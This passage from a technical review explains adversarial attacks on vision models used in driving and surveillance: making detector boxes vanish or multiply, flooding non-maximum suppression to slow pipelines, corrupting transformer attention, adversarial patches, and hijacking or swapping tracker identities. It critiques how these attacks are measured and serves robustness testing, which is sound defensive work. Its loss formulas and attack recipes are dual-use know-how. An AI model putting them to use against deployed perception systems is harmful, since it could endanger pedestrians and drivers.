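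Croce and colleagues' own robust networks, also trained only on adversarial images, held up best and scored almost as well as ordinary networks on clean images. However, their apparent robustness depends on how the tester averages the scores. For the smaller network, the attacks lowered the usual mIoU, which pools the pixels of each class over all images, from 72.1% to 32.8%. Averaged image by image, mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. Suppose one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels, of which the network finds 9,000, and another contains a bird of 100 pixels, which it misses completely. With no false positives, the pooled IoU for birds is 89%, but the average over the two images is 45%. Halmosi and colleagues infer that the network still segments large objects under attack but misses small ones, which would include distant pedestrians.

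*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) is much broader but uses weaker attacks. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations, including tests on ordinary image faults such as blur and fog. For segmentation, it runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps and keeps the worst score. Almost all the models failed completely at an ℓ∞ budget of 8, so they could not be ranked. Under ℓ2 attacks, models with higher clean scores also tended to be more robust. Architecture mattered more than size, and Mask2Former was more robust than InternImage despite having far fewer parameters.

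The benchmark found no clear link between clean accuracy and robustness for detectors. However, it tested them only with PGD and a closely related attack, because attacks designed for detectors would have had to be adapted to each architecture. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that this may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

### Choosing an attack set

One or two strong attacks are enough for an ordinary network, but the budgets should start low. When Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network, SEA cut its mIoU from 77.2% to 8.6% at a budget of half a level and to 0.6% at one level. Because of rounding, one level is the lowest useful budget in a camera pipeline.

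A network that is supposed to be robust should be tested with a larger set of attacks, such as the three SEA losses plus the two Adam attacks, because no single attack was strongest in every case. SEA has no black-box attack, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that works by hiding useful gradients. If accuracy does not fall to zero even at a very large budget, the attack is probably following misleading gradients. The tester should report pixel accuracy, both versions of mIoU and the IoU of the classes that matter most for safety.

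Testing with too few PGD steps can reverse the robustness ranking of segmentation networks. The table gives the mIoU that Gu and colleagues measured for three versions of PSPNet on street scenes at different numbers of steps.

| Attack used in training | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
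| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

The network trained with seven-step PGD seems the weakest of the three after 10 attack steps but is clearly the strongest after 100. After 20 steps, it still ranks slightly below the network trained with SegPGD. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses 20 steps and argues that this is enough to compare models, but these rankings suggest otherwise for networks with adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found large gains up to 300 steps and only about 0.1 percentage points more at 500.

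If the loss rises while the share of wrong pixels stays constant, the attack is using its steps on pixels that are already misclassified. If adding one more attack to the set sharply lowers the combined score, the set was too small. A network reported to be highly robust with no loss of clean accuracy should also get a second, stronger test, since the networks whose scores fell to zero in the ten-attack evaluation had mostly kept their clean accuracy.

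## Attacks on object detectors

A segmentation network labels a fixed set of pixels, so an attack can only change labels. An object detector also determines how many objects it reports and where they are, so an attack can make it miss objects, report nonexistent ones, assign wrong classes or misplace boxes. An attack can also slow the detector down while leaving most of its correct boxes in place.

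### How a detector arrives at its boxes

YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector, so it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Its head divides the backbone's features into grids of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li et al., 2019) counts 10,647 candidates per image, three for each cell. Each candidate has a position and size, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains an object) and a probability for every class. A candidate's confidence is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability.

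The software discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold, often 0.25. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then reports the most confident remaining candidate and deletes all others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set IoU, for example 0.45. It repeats this until no candidates are left.

A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a region proposal network, which marks regions that may contain an object. A second stage refines these regions and classifies them. Detection transformers such as DETR use a fixed set of learned queries instead of a dense grid of candidates. Each query returns one box or "no object". Training matches every true object to exactly one query, so the network learns to avoid duplicates and does not need NMS.

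### Making objects vanish, appear or change class

The training loss of a detector like YOLOv3 is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{obj} + \lambda_1 L_{noobj} + \lambda_2 L_{loc} + L_{class}$$

The first term of the loss rewards high objectness where there is an object, and the second rewards low objectness everywhere else. The other two penalise errors in position and class. An attacker can reuse this loss by keeping the weights fixed, replacing the correct answer with a false one and changing the image to reduce the loss. As *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) explains, deleting an object from the answer makes the detector miss it, while changing the object's class but keeping its box makes the detector mislabel it.

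Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built a family of attacks on this principle. For the vanishing attack, the false answer is an empty list. The terms for position and class then drop out, which leaves, apart from a constant factor,

$$L_{vanish} = -\sum_i \log(1 - C_i)$$

where C_i is the objectness of candidate i. The gradient of this loss with respect to a candidate's raw score is C_i itself, so a candidate with an objectness of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one with 0.01. The attack therefore concentrates on boxes that the detector still reports. This avoids the problem with average cross-entropy in segmentation, where pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient.

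Maximising the same loss makes false objects appear. The weighting helps less here because boxes that already have high objectness still get most of the weight. For mislabelling, the attack keeps the original boxes and replaces each class with the second most likely or the least likely one.

Chow, Liu and colleagues tested these attacks in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), with a budget of 8 levels and 10 steps. The table gives the mAP on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs.

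| Attack | Number of boxes | YOLOv3 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.4 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| Vanishing | far fewer | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Fabrication | far more | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | almost unchanged | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | almost unchanged | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The names of these attacks can be misleading. In the first TOG report, "fabrication" meant maximising the whole training loss for the objects the detector had originally found. The later paper uses essentially the same loss for its untargeted attack, which made Faster R-CNN detect false objects in three of four example images but nothing in the fourth, a picture of two cats. A tester who needs a particular failure should check the loss in the code and look at some of the outputs.

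Other attacks exploit the proposals of two-stage detectors. RAP lowers the objectness of the proposed regions and shifts any remaining boxes by pushing their offsets towards large, wrong values. The detector version of DAG first raises the overlap threshold for removing duplicate proposals to 0.9, so that many more remain, and then gives each one a random wrong class. Neither method works directly on a one-stage detector, which has no proposals.

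The untargeted TOG attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 2.6, compared with 3.6 for DAG and 4.8 for RAP. Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of these, but its average ℓ2 distortion was more than 20 times DAG's. DAG and RAP ran for more than 30 steps. The comparison shows that TOG is faster, but not that its loss is better at the same budget.

TOG also has a universal version that makes objects vanish. Its perturbation was computed from 12,800 training images and lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 14.2, while the image-specific attack in the same report lowered it to 0.3. The gap was wider on SSD512, where the universal attack lowered mAP to 46.2 and the image-specific attack lowered it to 9.9. These are white-box results because computing the perturbation required the detector's weights. Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because adding the finished perturbation requires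 no access to the detector.

### Flooding non-maximum suppression

NMS can only remove duplicates that overlap. Suppose two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels have centres 10 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 0.6, so NMS deletes the less confident one. If an attack halves the width and height of both boxes without moving their centres, the IoU falls to 0.33 and NMS keeps both.

Daedalus applies this to thousands of candidates by minimising

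$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[(c_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

where c_i is a candidate's confidence, w_i and h_i are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The first term gets candidates past the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks them until they no longer overlap. Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the overlap of every pair directly. At a medium attack strength, that version succeeded on four of ten images and took about 40 minutes per image. The simpler loss succeeded on all ten in about 22 minutes each.

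On YOLOv3, between 90% and 99.9% of the boxes left after NMS were false. Soft-NMS, which lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did not help because it also depends on overlap. It is hard to tell how visible the attack was, because it sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and the reported distortions don't fit the stated pixel scale of 0 to 1. The reported average ℓ2 distortions reach 14,391, but the maximum for a 416 by 416 colour image on that scale is about 721. The published figures must use another unit or be squared.

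Flooding also takes time. If no box suppresses another, NMS compares the first box with all the others, the second with all that remain, and so on. For n candidates this makes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs, and with 2,000 there are 1,999,000, so 20 times as many candidates require about 400 times as many comparisons.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, use this to delay the pipeline with a universal perturbation. (They call the worst case factorial, but the procedure they describe is quadratic, as in the formula above.) Their loss has three parts:

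- For each candidate below the confidence threshold, the distance to that threshold. Candidates that have passed it no longer count, so the attack does not spend effort on making them more confident.
- The average area of the candidates that enter NMS.
- The loss of overlap between the boxes reported for the clean image and the closest boxes reported under attack, which keeps the real objects detected.

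The third part makes the attack harder to notice but also weaker. Without it, about 19,200 candidates entered NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. When the third part had 30% of the combined weight of the first and third parts, the attack added 13,800 candidates and the detector found 56% of the original objects. At that weight, the perturbation created phantom objects mainly towards the sides of the image, where driving scenes contain fewer real ones.

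Shapira and colleagues' preferred setting preserved 77% of the objects and increased total processing time by 45%. In a separate video test, processing slowed from about 40 frames per second to 16. The delay is far smaller than the growth in comparisons because the network's own computation takes no longer than before and a graphics processor can compare many boxes at once. The actual delay therefore depends on the hardware as well as the number of pairs. Random patterns of the same strength slightly shortened the NMS step, so noise alone did not cause the delay.

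### Replacing the loss for detection transformers

These losses are poorly suited to detection transformers. RAP and DAG act on region proposals, which these models do not have. The models also do not use NMS, so shrinking boxes does not let duplicates through. The number of queries caps the number of boxes, so an attack cannot flood the detector itself, although false boxes may still delay a tracker that receives them.

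Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attack the transformer's encoder instead. The encoder receives the backbone's features as a sequence of tokens, one for each position in the image, and lets each token gather information from others. For token t, it computes a raw score z for every token s, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and forms the weighted average

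$$o_t = \sum_s A_{ts} v_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{tj}}}$$

where v_s is the information from token s. The queries later read these averages to find and classify objects.

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and select the tokens that lie inside boxes with a confidence above 0.5.
2. Record the raw scores of these tokens and replace them with a corrupted target.
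3. Use PGD to change the image until the actual scores come as close as possible to the target, measured by the mean squared difference.

The loss contains no boxes or classes. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four targets, with a budget of 8 levels and 10 steps. The table shows what each target does to a token with raw scores of (4, 1, 0), and gives the mAP of two detectors on the COCO dataset. The detectors are DETR, in which every token can attend to every other, and DINO, a descendant of DETR (unrelated to the DINOv2 backbones) in which each token attends to only a few learned positions.

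| Target | Scores in the example | Weights in the example | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise in the image | – | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion: make all scores equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: reverse the order | 0, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression: move the peak to the least attended token | 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
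| Permutation: shuffle the scores | 1, 0, 4 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.94 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

Attacking the raw scores works better than attacking the weights. In the example, the largest weight is 0.94. At that value, the softmax passes on only about 6% of a small change in the score, so a loss on the weights produces a weak gradient. With dispersion on DETR, attacking the weights left an mAP of 7.96, while attacking the raw scores left 0.97.

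The strongest earlier attack in the comparison is AFOG (Yahn et al., 2025), which lowered DETR to 4.1 and DINO to 7.3 with the same budget and number of steps. AFOG optimises a detection loss, so optimising a loss on a transformer's outputs can still do severe damage. DAG and RAP left DETR at 28.6 and 24.7, but those tests used perturbations computed on another model. Their weaker results may be due to poor transfer as much as to the choice of loss.

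The lead over AFOG is also less consistent than it appears from the headline figures. Jayasundara and colleagues took AFOG's results from its paper and chose the best of four targets for each of the two detectors. When they used dispersion throughout, the mAP of DINO-Swin-L was 4.73. On a version of DINO with a ConvNeXt backbone, their attack was marginally weaker than AFOG, with an mAP of 3.98 against AFOG's 3.9. On the largest model, EVA, the mAP was 11.56 under their attack and 12.2 under AFOG.

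They conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure because all four ways of corrupting it work. However, the perturbation also changes the backbone features as it passes through the backbone. The comparison lacks a cosine attack on the victim's backbone features, which would show how much of the damage requires an attention loss. The results are also mainly mAP scores, which do not show whether objects vanished or only changed class.

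### Patches and the influence of context

An adversarial patch on an object can hide it or change its label. A patch beside an object can also hide it, because detectors, like segmentation networks, use an object's surroundings. In DETR, the patch can be anywhere in the image because every position can attend to every other. Some attacks therefore optimise a patch to draw the attention of nearly all tokens away from the real objects. This does not work directly on DINO, because its tokens do not all attend to a single position where a patch could be placed. One attack on this kind of attention uses two patches, with the first redirecting nearby tokens to the second.

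The 40 by 40 pixel patch DPatch reduced mAP from 65.7 to zero and worked to some extent regardless of its location, according to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own attack, PatchBandit, uses only the detector's confidence scores. It tries a position on a grid, makes random variations of the patch there, and moves the pixel values towards the variations that lowered the score most. When progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

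An attack counts as successful if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at or below 0.10. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with the one-stage detector YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with the transformer YOLOS. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. The results cover one model per family, so they do not show that transformers in general resist patches better.

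The success rate also combines different kinds of failure. In one example, the detector labelled a boat as a cat with a confidence of 0.92, which counts as suppression of the boat although the detector still reports an object. The results don't separate patches on an object from patches beside it, so they provide little evidence about the effect of context. A patch on an object may succeed partly by covering it. The number of queries needed to attack YOLOv5 is unclear, since the paper gives a median of 49 in one table and 1,079 in another.

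A printed patch designed for a bottle made YOLOv5 report a chair in one photograph and a television in another. In two other photographs with different bottles, the detector still reported a bottle, at confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. Both would count as failed attacks under the digital test's criterion, although a robot reaching for the bottle could still miss it.

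As with segmentation, a tester can isolate the effect of context by scoring only what the patch does not cover. The control should be a plain grey patch of the same size and in the same position. When the patch is on an object, this control also shows how much of the drop in detection performance comes from covering the object.

Changes to the background can stop a detector from finding objects, even without a visible patch. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* adds one fixed pattern to every frame of a surveillance video. The attack penalises the pattern's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This favours patterns built from a few simple combinations of rows and columns, which in practice lie mostly in the background. The attack cut the number of boxes returned by the detector Mask R-CNN to 6% of the original on one set of videos and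 19% on another. The best competing attack cut it to 63% and 34%.

The evidence for calling the attack "universal" is limited. Each pattern is specific to one clip from a fixed camera, and the paper reports no tests on frames outside those used in the attack. One competing method, as printed, minimises the loss that the others maximise. This might explain why it left the number of boxes on the first set almost unchanged. A ratio of box counts is also a weak measure, because a detector that misses ten real objects and adds ten false ones would score 100%.

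### Choosing a loss and interpreting mAP

The loss should match the failure that would do most harm in the pipeline, and the tester should measure that failure directly.

| Failure | What the loss changes | What to report besides mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Objects vanish | Lowers objectness | Share of original boxes with no overlapping box under attack |
| Objects appear | Raises objectness | Number of false boxes per image |
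| Objects change class | Raises a wrong class and preserves the boxes | Share of objects with a correct box and the wrong class |
| Boxes shift | Moves the coordinates | Distance between the old and new centres |
| Detector slows down | Raises confidence to the threshold and shrinks boxes | Candidates entering NMS and time per frame |

For a detection transformer, the tester can add an attention loss to search for any failure, then use the first four measures to identify which one occurred. Published success rates also need careful reading. Chow and colleagues count a fabrication attack as successful on an image if the number of boxes increases, whether by one or by a thousand.

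An attack can reduce a detector's mean average precision (mAP) to near zero even if the detector still locates the objects. Suppose a detector finds the only pedestrian in an image with a confidence of 0.8. If an attack adds 99 false pedestrians with a confidence of 0.9, average precision falls from 1 to 0.01, even though the correct box remains. If the attack instead causes the detector to label the pedestrian as a cyclist, average precision for pedestrians falls to zero, but a car that brakes for both would still stop.

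mAP can stay high when the pipeline fails, because it ranks boxes by confidence but ignores the confidence values themselves. If an attack reduces every confidence to a fifth, so that 0.9 becomes 0.18, the ranking and the mAP stay the same as long as the evaluation includes low-confidence boxes. A pipeline with a threshold of 0.25 would then pass no boxes to the tracker. The tester should therefore also count correct and false boxes at the threshold the pipeline uses.

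The mAP score also depends on how much overlap a correct box requires. A box shifted sideways by 33% of its width still has an IoU of just over 0.5 with the true one. It counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.5, but COCO averages mAP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and the box passes only the first. The 42.1 for DETR and the 83.4 for YOLOv3 come from different datasets and use different overlap rules, so they do not show which detector is better.

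## Attacks on object trackers

A detector processes each frame separately, while a tracker carries information from one frame to the next. The tracker fills gaps when the detector briefly misses an object, and it ignores false boxes that appear only once or twice. An attack can therefore fool the detector for a few frames without changing what the planner receives. But a tracker that has stored a wrong position, identity or appearance can keep making the error after the attack has stopped.

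### From boxes to tracks

Most driving systems follow objects by linking detections. A multi-object tracker keeps a list of tracks, each with an identity, a box and a velocity, and updates the list in every frame:

1. Predict where each track's box should now be, usually with a Kalman filter.
2. Match the detector's new boxes to the predicted ones (data association).
3. Correct the position and velocity of every matched track.
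4. Start a new track once the detector has found an unmatched object in H frames in a row.
5. Delete a track after R frames without a match.

For a box with horizontal position x and velocity v, in pixels per frame, the prediction and the correction amount to

$$\hat{x} = x + v, \qquad x' = \hat{x} + g_x(z - \hat{x}), \qquad v' = v + g_v(z - \hat{x})$$

where z is the position of the matched box, and x′ and v′ are the corrected values. The filter computes the gains g_x and g_v from the errors it expects in the detections and in its own predictions. If a developer sets the expected detection error (the measurement noise) low, the gains are high and each new box changes the track more. The filter treats vertical position and box size in much the same way.

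Trackers usually match boxes by overlap. The tracker computes the IoU between every predicted box and every newly detected box, turns it into a cost that falls as overlap rises, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. It rejects pairs that overlap too little. Some trackers, such as Deep SORT, also compare appearance, using a vector that a separate network computes for each box.

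### Hijacking a track

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) use the recommended settings for video at 30 frames per second, H = 6 and R = 60, under which an attack that only hides a car must succeed in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker deletes the car's track. They say this requires a success rate of over 98% per frame, which no existing attack had reached, according to them. The real requirement is stricter, because if frames were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would succeed 60 times in a row only 36% of the time.

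Their alternative, tracker hijacking, hides the true box and adds a false one slightly to one side. The attack chooses the offset δ by solving

$$\max_\delta M(d+\delta, T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(d+\delta, T) \le \lambda, \quad \mathrm{IoU}(d+\delta, P) \ge \gamma$$

where d is the true box, T the existing track, M the matching cost, λ the highest cost the tracker accepts, P the area of an adversarial patch and γ a minimum overlap. The false box therefore lies as far from the track as it can while still matching it. The second condition keeps the box over the patch, where the attacker's pixels influence the detector most. The attack then optimises the patch with one loss term that suppresses the true box and another that creates the false one.

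Suppose an object 40 pixels wide stands still at position 0, the filter's gains are 0.6 for position and 0.3 for velocity, and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of 0.3 or more. In one frame, the attack replaces the true box with one 10 pixels to the right. The filter moves the track to 6 and gives it a velocity of 3, so it predicts position 9 for the next frame. A box at 9 overlaps the object with an IoU of 31/49, or 0.63. If the detector works normally in that frame, the true box matches, the filter moves the track back to 3.6 with a velocity of 0.3, and the error soon disappears.

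The table shows what happens if the attack continues and places each false box 10 pixels beyond the latest prediction.

| False boxes so far | Position of false box | Corrected position | Velocity | Next prediction | IoU of prediction with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 31 | 27 | 9 | 36 | 0.05 |

After three false boxes, the true box no longer matches the track. The old track keeps moving right at 9 pixels per frame until the tracker deletes it, while the real object has no track until the detector has found it in H frames.

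A larger offset works faster. A false box offset by 21 pixels barely matches and moves the next prediction by 18.9 pixels, from which the track would still recover. If the attack hides the object for one more frame, the track drifts to 25.2 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.23 and the match fails. Jia and colleagues use the same shortcut, with a false box only in the first attacked frame. With these gains, a single false box of the right size can't hijack the track alone, because the prediction moves by only 0.9 times the offset, which must itself stay within matching range. If the two gains add up to more than 1, one attacked frame can be enough.

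Jia and colleagues tested the attack on the detector YOLOv3 with 20 driving clips. In ten clips, they tried to move the track of a parked car into the lane, and in the other ten, they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of it. Hijacking took two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded in nearly 100% of cases, while a patch that only hid the car succeeded in at most about 25% when the attack lasted fewer than R frames. With one attacked frame, hijacking succeeded in 50% of cases when the measurement noise was 0.1 and in 30% when it was 0.01. The lower success rate at 0.01 is surprising, because lower expected noise gives a false box more weight, but the difference is only four clips.

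The researchers also chose the clips by hand from a set of 100, and they edited the frames digitally instead of filming a printed patch. They counted an attack as successful if the true box matched no existing track once the attack had stopped, which is weak evidence of how a car would react. The two scenarios also differ in severity. A false track in the lane can last for R frames (two seconds), while a real car that loses its track is missing for only H frames (0.2 seconds), in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels less than 6 metres.

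### Swapping two neighbours

When two people walk close together, an attacker can make the tracker swap their tracks without inventing a new trajectory. Suppose two tracks predict boxes at positions 0 and 10, and the detector finds the two people at 2 and 11, with all boxes 40 pixels wide. If each match costs 1 minus IoU, the correct pairing has a total cost of 0.14 and the swapped one 0.76. If an attack moves only the second person's box, from 11 to −5, the correct pairing costs 0.64 and the swapped one 0.56. The Hungarian algorithm then assigns the first person's box to the second person's track, even though the attack did not move that box.

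Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, attack position and appearance together. For two overlapping people i and j, the appearance part minimises

$$L = \sum_{k \in \{i,j\}} \left[\mathrm{sim}(a_k, f_k) - \mathrm{sim}(a_{\tilde{k}}, f_k)\right]$$

where f is the appearance vector in the current frame, a the one stored in the track, k̃ the other person, and sim the cosine similarity. Each person comes to resemble the other's track. The position part weakens the detector's peak at each person's centre and raises a new one a few pixels closer to the other track. It moves this target in small steps during the optimisation, so the detector never has to produce a box far from any existing response.

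The swap lasts because the tracker keeps updating the stored appearance:

$$a_t = \alpha\, a_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, f_t$$

With α = 0.9, for example, more than 90% of the stored appearance comes from the wrong person after 22 more frames. By then, position and appearance both support the wrong match, so clean frames reinforce the error instead of correcting it. MOTA would count this as two identity switches.

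Lin and colleagues compared the attack with hijacking and with an attack that hides the person from the detector. FairMOT uses position and appearance, while ByteTrack, as tested here, uses only position. The table gives the percentage of tracks that no longer followed the right person after an attack on at most 20 frames per track. MOT20 has denser crowds than MOT17.

| Attack | FairMOT, MOT17 | ByteTrack, MOT17 | FairMOT, MOT20 | ByteTrack, MOT20 |
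|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide from detector | 82.8 | 70.4 | 84.0 | 61.9 |
| Hijack | 79.2 | 67.5 | 84.0 | 58.7 |
| Switch | 91.0 | 91.1 | 96.5 | 94.8 |

On MOT20, switching needed an average of 3.9 attacked frames with FairMOT and 3.5 with ByteTrack, while hijacking needed 7.1 and 8.2. Random noise succeeded on fewer than 15% of tracks in every test. When only one frame was attacked, switching succeeded on just 14% to 19% of FairMOT's tracks.

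The comparison favours switching because every attack started when the target overlapped a neighbour with an IoU above 0.2, a condition that switching exploits and hijacking does not use. However, about 80% of pedestrians met this condition at some point in most scenes, and 90% did in the densest. The results also show that the near-perfect success of hijacking on 20 driving clips does not carry over to crowds. Hiding the target worked much better here than in the driving clips, perhaps because a neighbour's box was available to take over the track.

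The appearance features offered little protection. In one video, they favoured the wrong person for a while even without an attack. Removing the position part of the attack on FairMOT lowered its success rate on MOT17 from 91.0% to 81.2%, while removing the appearance part lowered it only to 90.0%.

### When attacking the detector is enough

In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude that perturbing the detector alone is sufficient, which seems to contradict Jia and colleagues. They attacked YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 in the driving simulator CARLA and passed the boxes to the trackers SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT. Their loss does not involve the trackers. It raises the confidence of all candidate boxes and shrinks them, like the flooding attacks on non-maximum suppression.

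With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. Under attack, the choice of detector affected the score more than the choice of tracker, since scores differed by about ten points between detectors and only about two between trackers.

Jia and colleagues test whether attacking a few frames can remove one object's track, while Wu and colleagues attack 300 consecutive frames and score everything the tracker reports. In the worst case, MOTA was −772.6%, or 8.7 errors for every true object. Most of these errors were probably false boxes, since the images show large numbers of them. A tracker that followed every car perfectly but also reported eight false boxes per car would have a HOTA of 33%. The published scores therefore do not show how many real vehicles the trackers lost.

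Wu and colleagues call their stronger attack image-specific, but they update a single perturbation by one step per frame and carry it over to the next frame. The attack is weak at the start of each video and improves as the scene continues. A fresh PGD search on every frame might do more damage. They set the perturbation budget to 8, presumably in intensity levels.

Their universal perturbation was generally less effective, partly because many of its false boxes had irrelevant classes. YOLOv3 mostly labelled them as birds and YOLOv4 as chairs, and a driving system that tracks only vehicles often discards both. An attacker could avoid this by raising only the scores of vehicle classes. Tests therefore have to apply the pipeline's class filter before the tracker, or the results will include false boxes that the product would never track. The perturbation may also look more general than it is,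 because the researchers trained it on the map that generalised best to the others, and they seem to have chosen that map using the test results.

### Slowing the tracker down

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) shows that flooding can delay the tracker even when the detector before it does not use non-maximum suppression. With T tracks and D boxes, the tracker computes T × D matching costs, and the Hungarian algorithm's running time can grow with the cube of the larger of T and D. If there are ten tracks and a flood raises the number of boxes from 10 to 40, the number of matching costs rises from 100 to 400, and then to 1,600 once the false boxes have become tracks as well.

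The attack maximises a flood term and a spread term:

$$L_{flood} = \sum_i w_i, \qquad L_{spread} = \mathrm{Var}_w(b_x) + \mathrm{Var}_w(b_y), \qquad w_i = \sigma\left(\alpha(c_i - \tau)\right)$$

Here c_i is the confidence of candidate i, τ the detection threshold, σ the sigmoid function, b_x and b_y the coordinates of the box centres, and Var_w the variance weighted by w. The weights w_i give a smooth count of the boxes above the threshold. With τ = 0.25 and α = 50, a confidence of 0.24 counts as 0.38 and one of 0.26 as 0.62. The spread term moves the false boxes apart. Four boxes at positions 10, 40, 60 and 90 are more likely to become four lasting tracks than four boxes between 48 and 52, although the benefit depends on how the tracker handles duplicates.

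The flood term has almost no gradient for candidates far below the threshold. A confidence of 0.05 gives a weight of about 0.00005, and raising the confidence slightly barely changes that weight. This may be why the term worked poorly on RT-DETR, a detection transformer with only 300 queries. For that model, the researchers penalise each query by the amount its confidence falls below 0.55.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues used KITTI driving videos to compute one universal perturbation for each detector and perturbation budget, and timed the pipeline on an embedded computer. The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal in every test. The table shows how much longer detection and tracking took together, and how many frames missed the 33-millisecond deadline.

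| Detector and tracker | 8 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n, ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% missed | 2.59×, 0% | 6.90×, 62% |
| YOLOv10-n, OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% | 4.37×, 17% | 13.54×, 100% |
| YOLOv10-n, BoT-SORT | 1.14×, 12% | 1.51×, 70% | 3.30×, 100% |
| YOLO26-n, ByteTrack | 1.18×, 0% | 3.08×, 0% | 3.10×, 0% |
| RT-DETR-l, ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% | 1.41×, 0% | 1.90×, 26% |

At 8 levels, the attack caused a measurable delay but made frames late only with BoT-SORT. In the configuration shown here, that tracker spends about 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame estimating camera motion, regardless of how many boxes it receives. It already missed 7% of deadlines at 4 levels, where the attack slowed it by only 1%. This fixed processing time also makes its slowdown look small as a ratio. In a separate test of the tracker alone, the same flood slowed it 3.08-fold without motion estimation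 and 1.23-fold with it. Testers should therefore report delays in milliseconds as well as ratios.

Raising the perturbation budget from 16 to 32 levels helped the flooding attack much less on YOLO26 than on YOLOv10. The number of boxes per frame rose from 88 to 98 on YOLO26 and from 65 to 238 on YOLOv10. Results also varied between perturbations with the same nominal settings. At 8 levels, one perturbation raised RT-DETR's output from 23 boxes per frame to 37, and another raised it to 65.

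The delay lasts because the tracker keeps each false track for up to 30 frames after its last match. In one recording, the tracker normally handled about four tracks in 0.8 milliseconds. Under attack, it held 10 to 17 tracks and took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds throughout the sequence.

The timing results assume that the tracker starts only after the detector has finished. If they process successive frames in parallel, a longer tracking step does not reduce throughput until it takes more time than the detector. Beyond that point, the frame rate falls in proportion to the tracker's own slowdown. The researchers did not measure whether the trackers still followed the real objects. Their noise control covered only six frames. In those frames, noise of 8 levels left the number of boxes almost unchanged at about 7.5 per frame, while the attack raised it to 10.5. The 593 test frames come from an apparently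 random 80/20 split of pooled frames, so some may be near-copies of training frames. On four complete recordings kept out of training, the average slowdown with ByteTrack was between 1.05 and 1.29.

### Templates and the early attacks on them

A single-object tracker follows one target that the user marks in the first frame. A Siamese tracker scores each position u in the search region by its similarity to the stored template, roughly

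$$s(u) = \varphi(z) \cdot \varphi(x)_u$$

where φ stands for the network's features, z for the template and x for the search region. Changing x affects one frame, but changing z affects the whole video.

Lin and colleagues describe both tailored and generic attacks. An early "one-shot" attack perturbs only the template, but computing the perturbation requires going through every frame of the video. The cooling-shrinking attack trains a network to generate noise for the search regions, so that the tracker no longer finds the target there. The IoU attack works without gradients. It changes the image step by step and keeps changes that reduce the overlap between the new predicted box and the original one. The cooling-shrinking and IoU attacks both have to perturb every frame. Liu and colleagues reduced this burden with a universal pattern against SiamRPN++, which the attacker computes only once.

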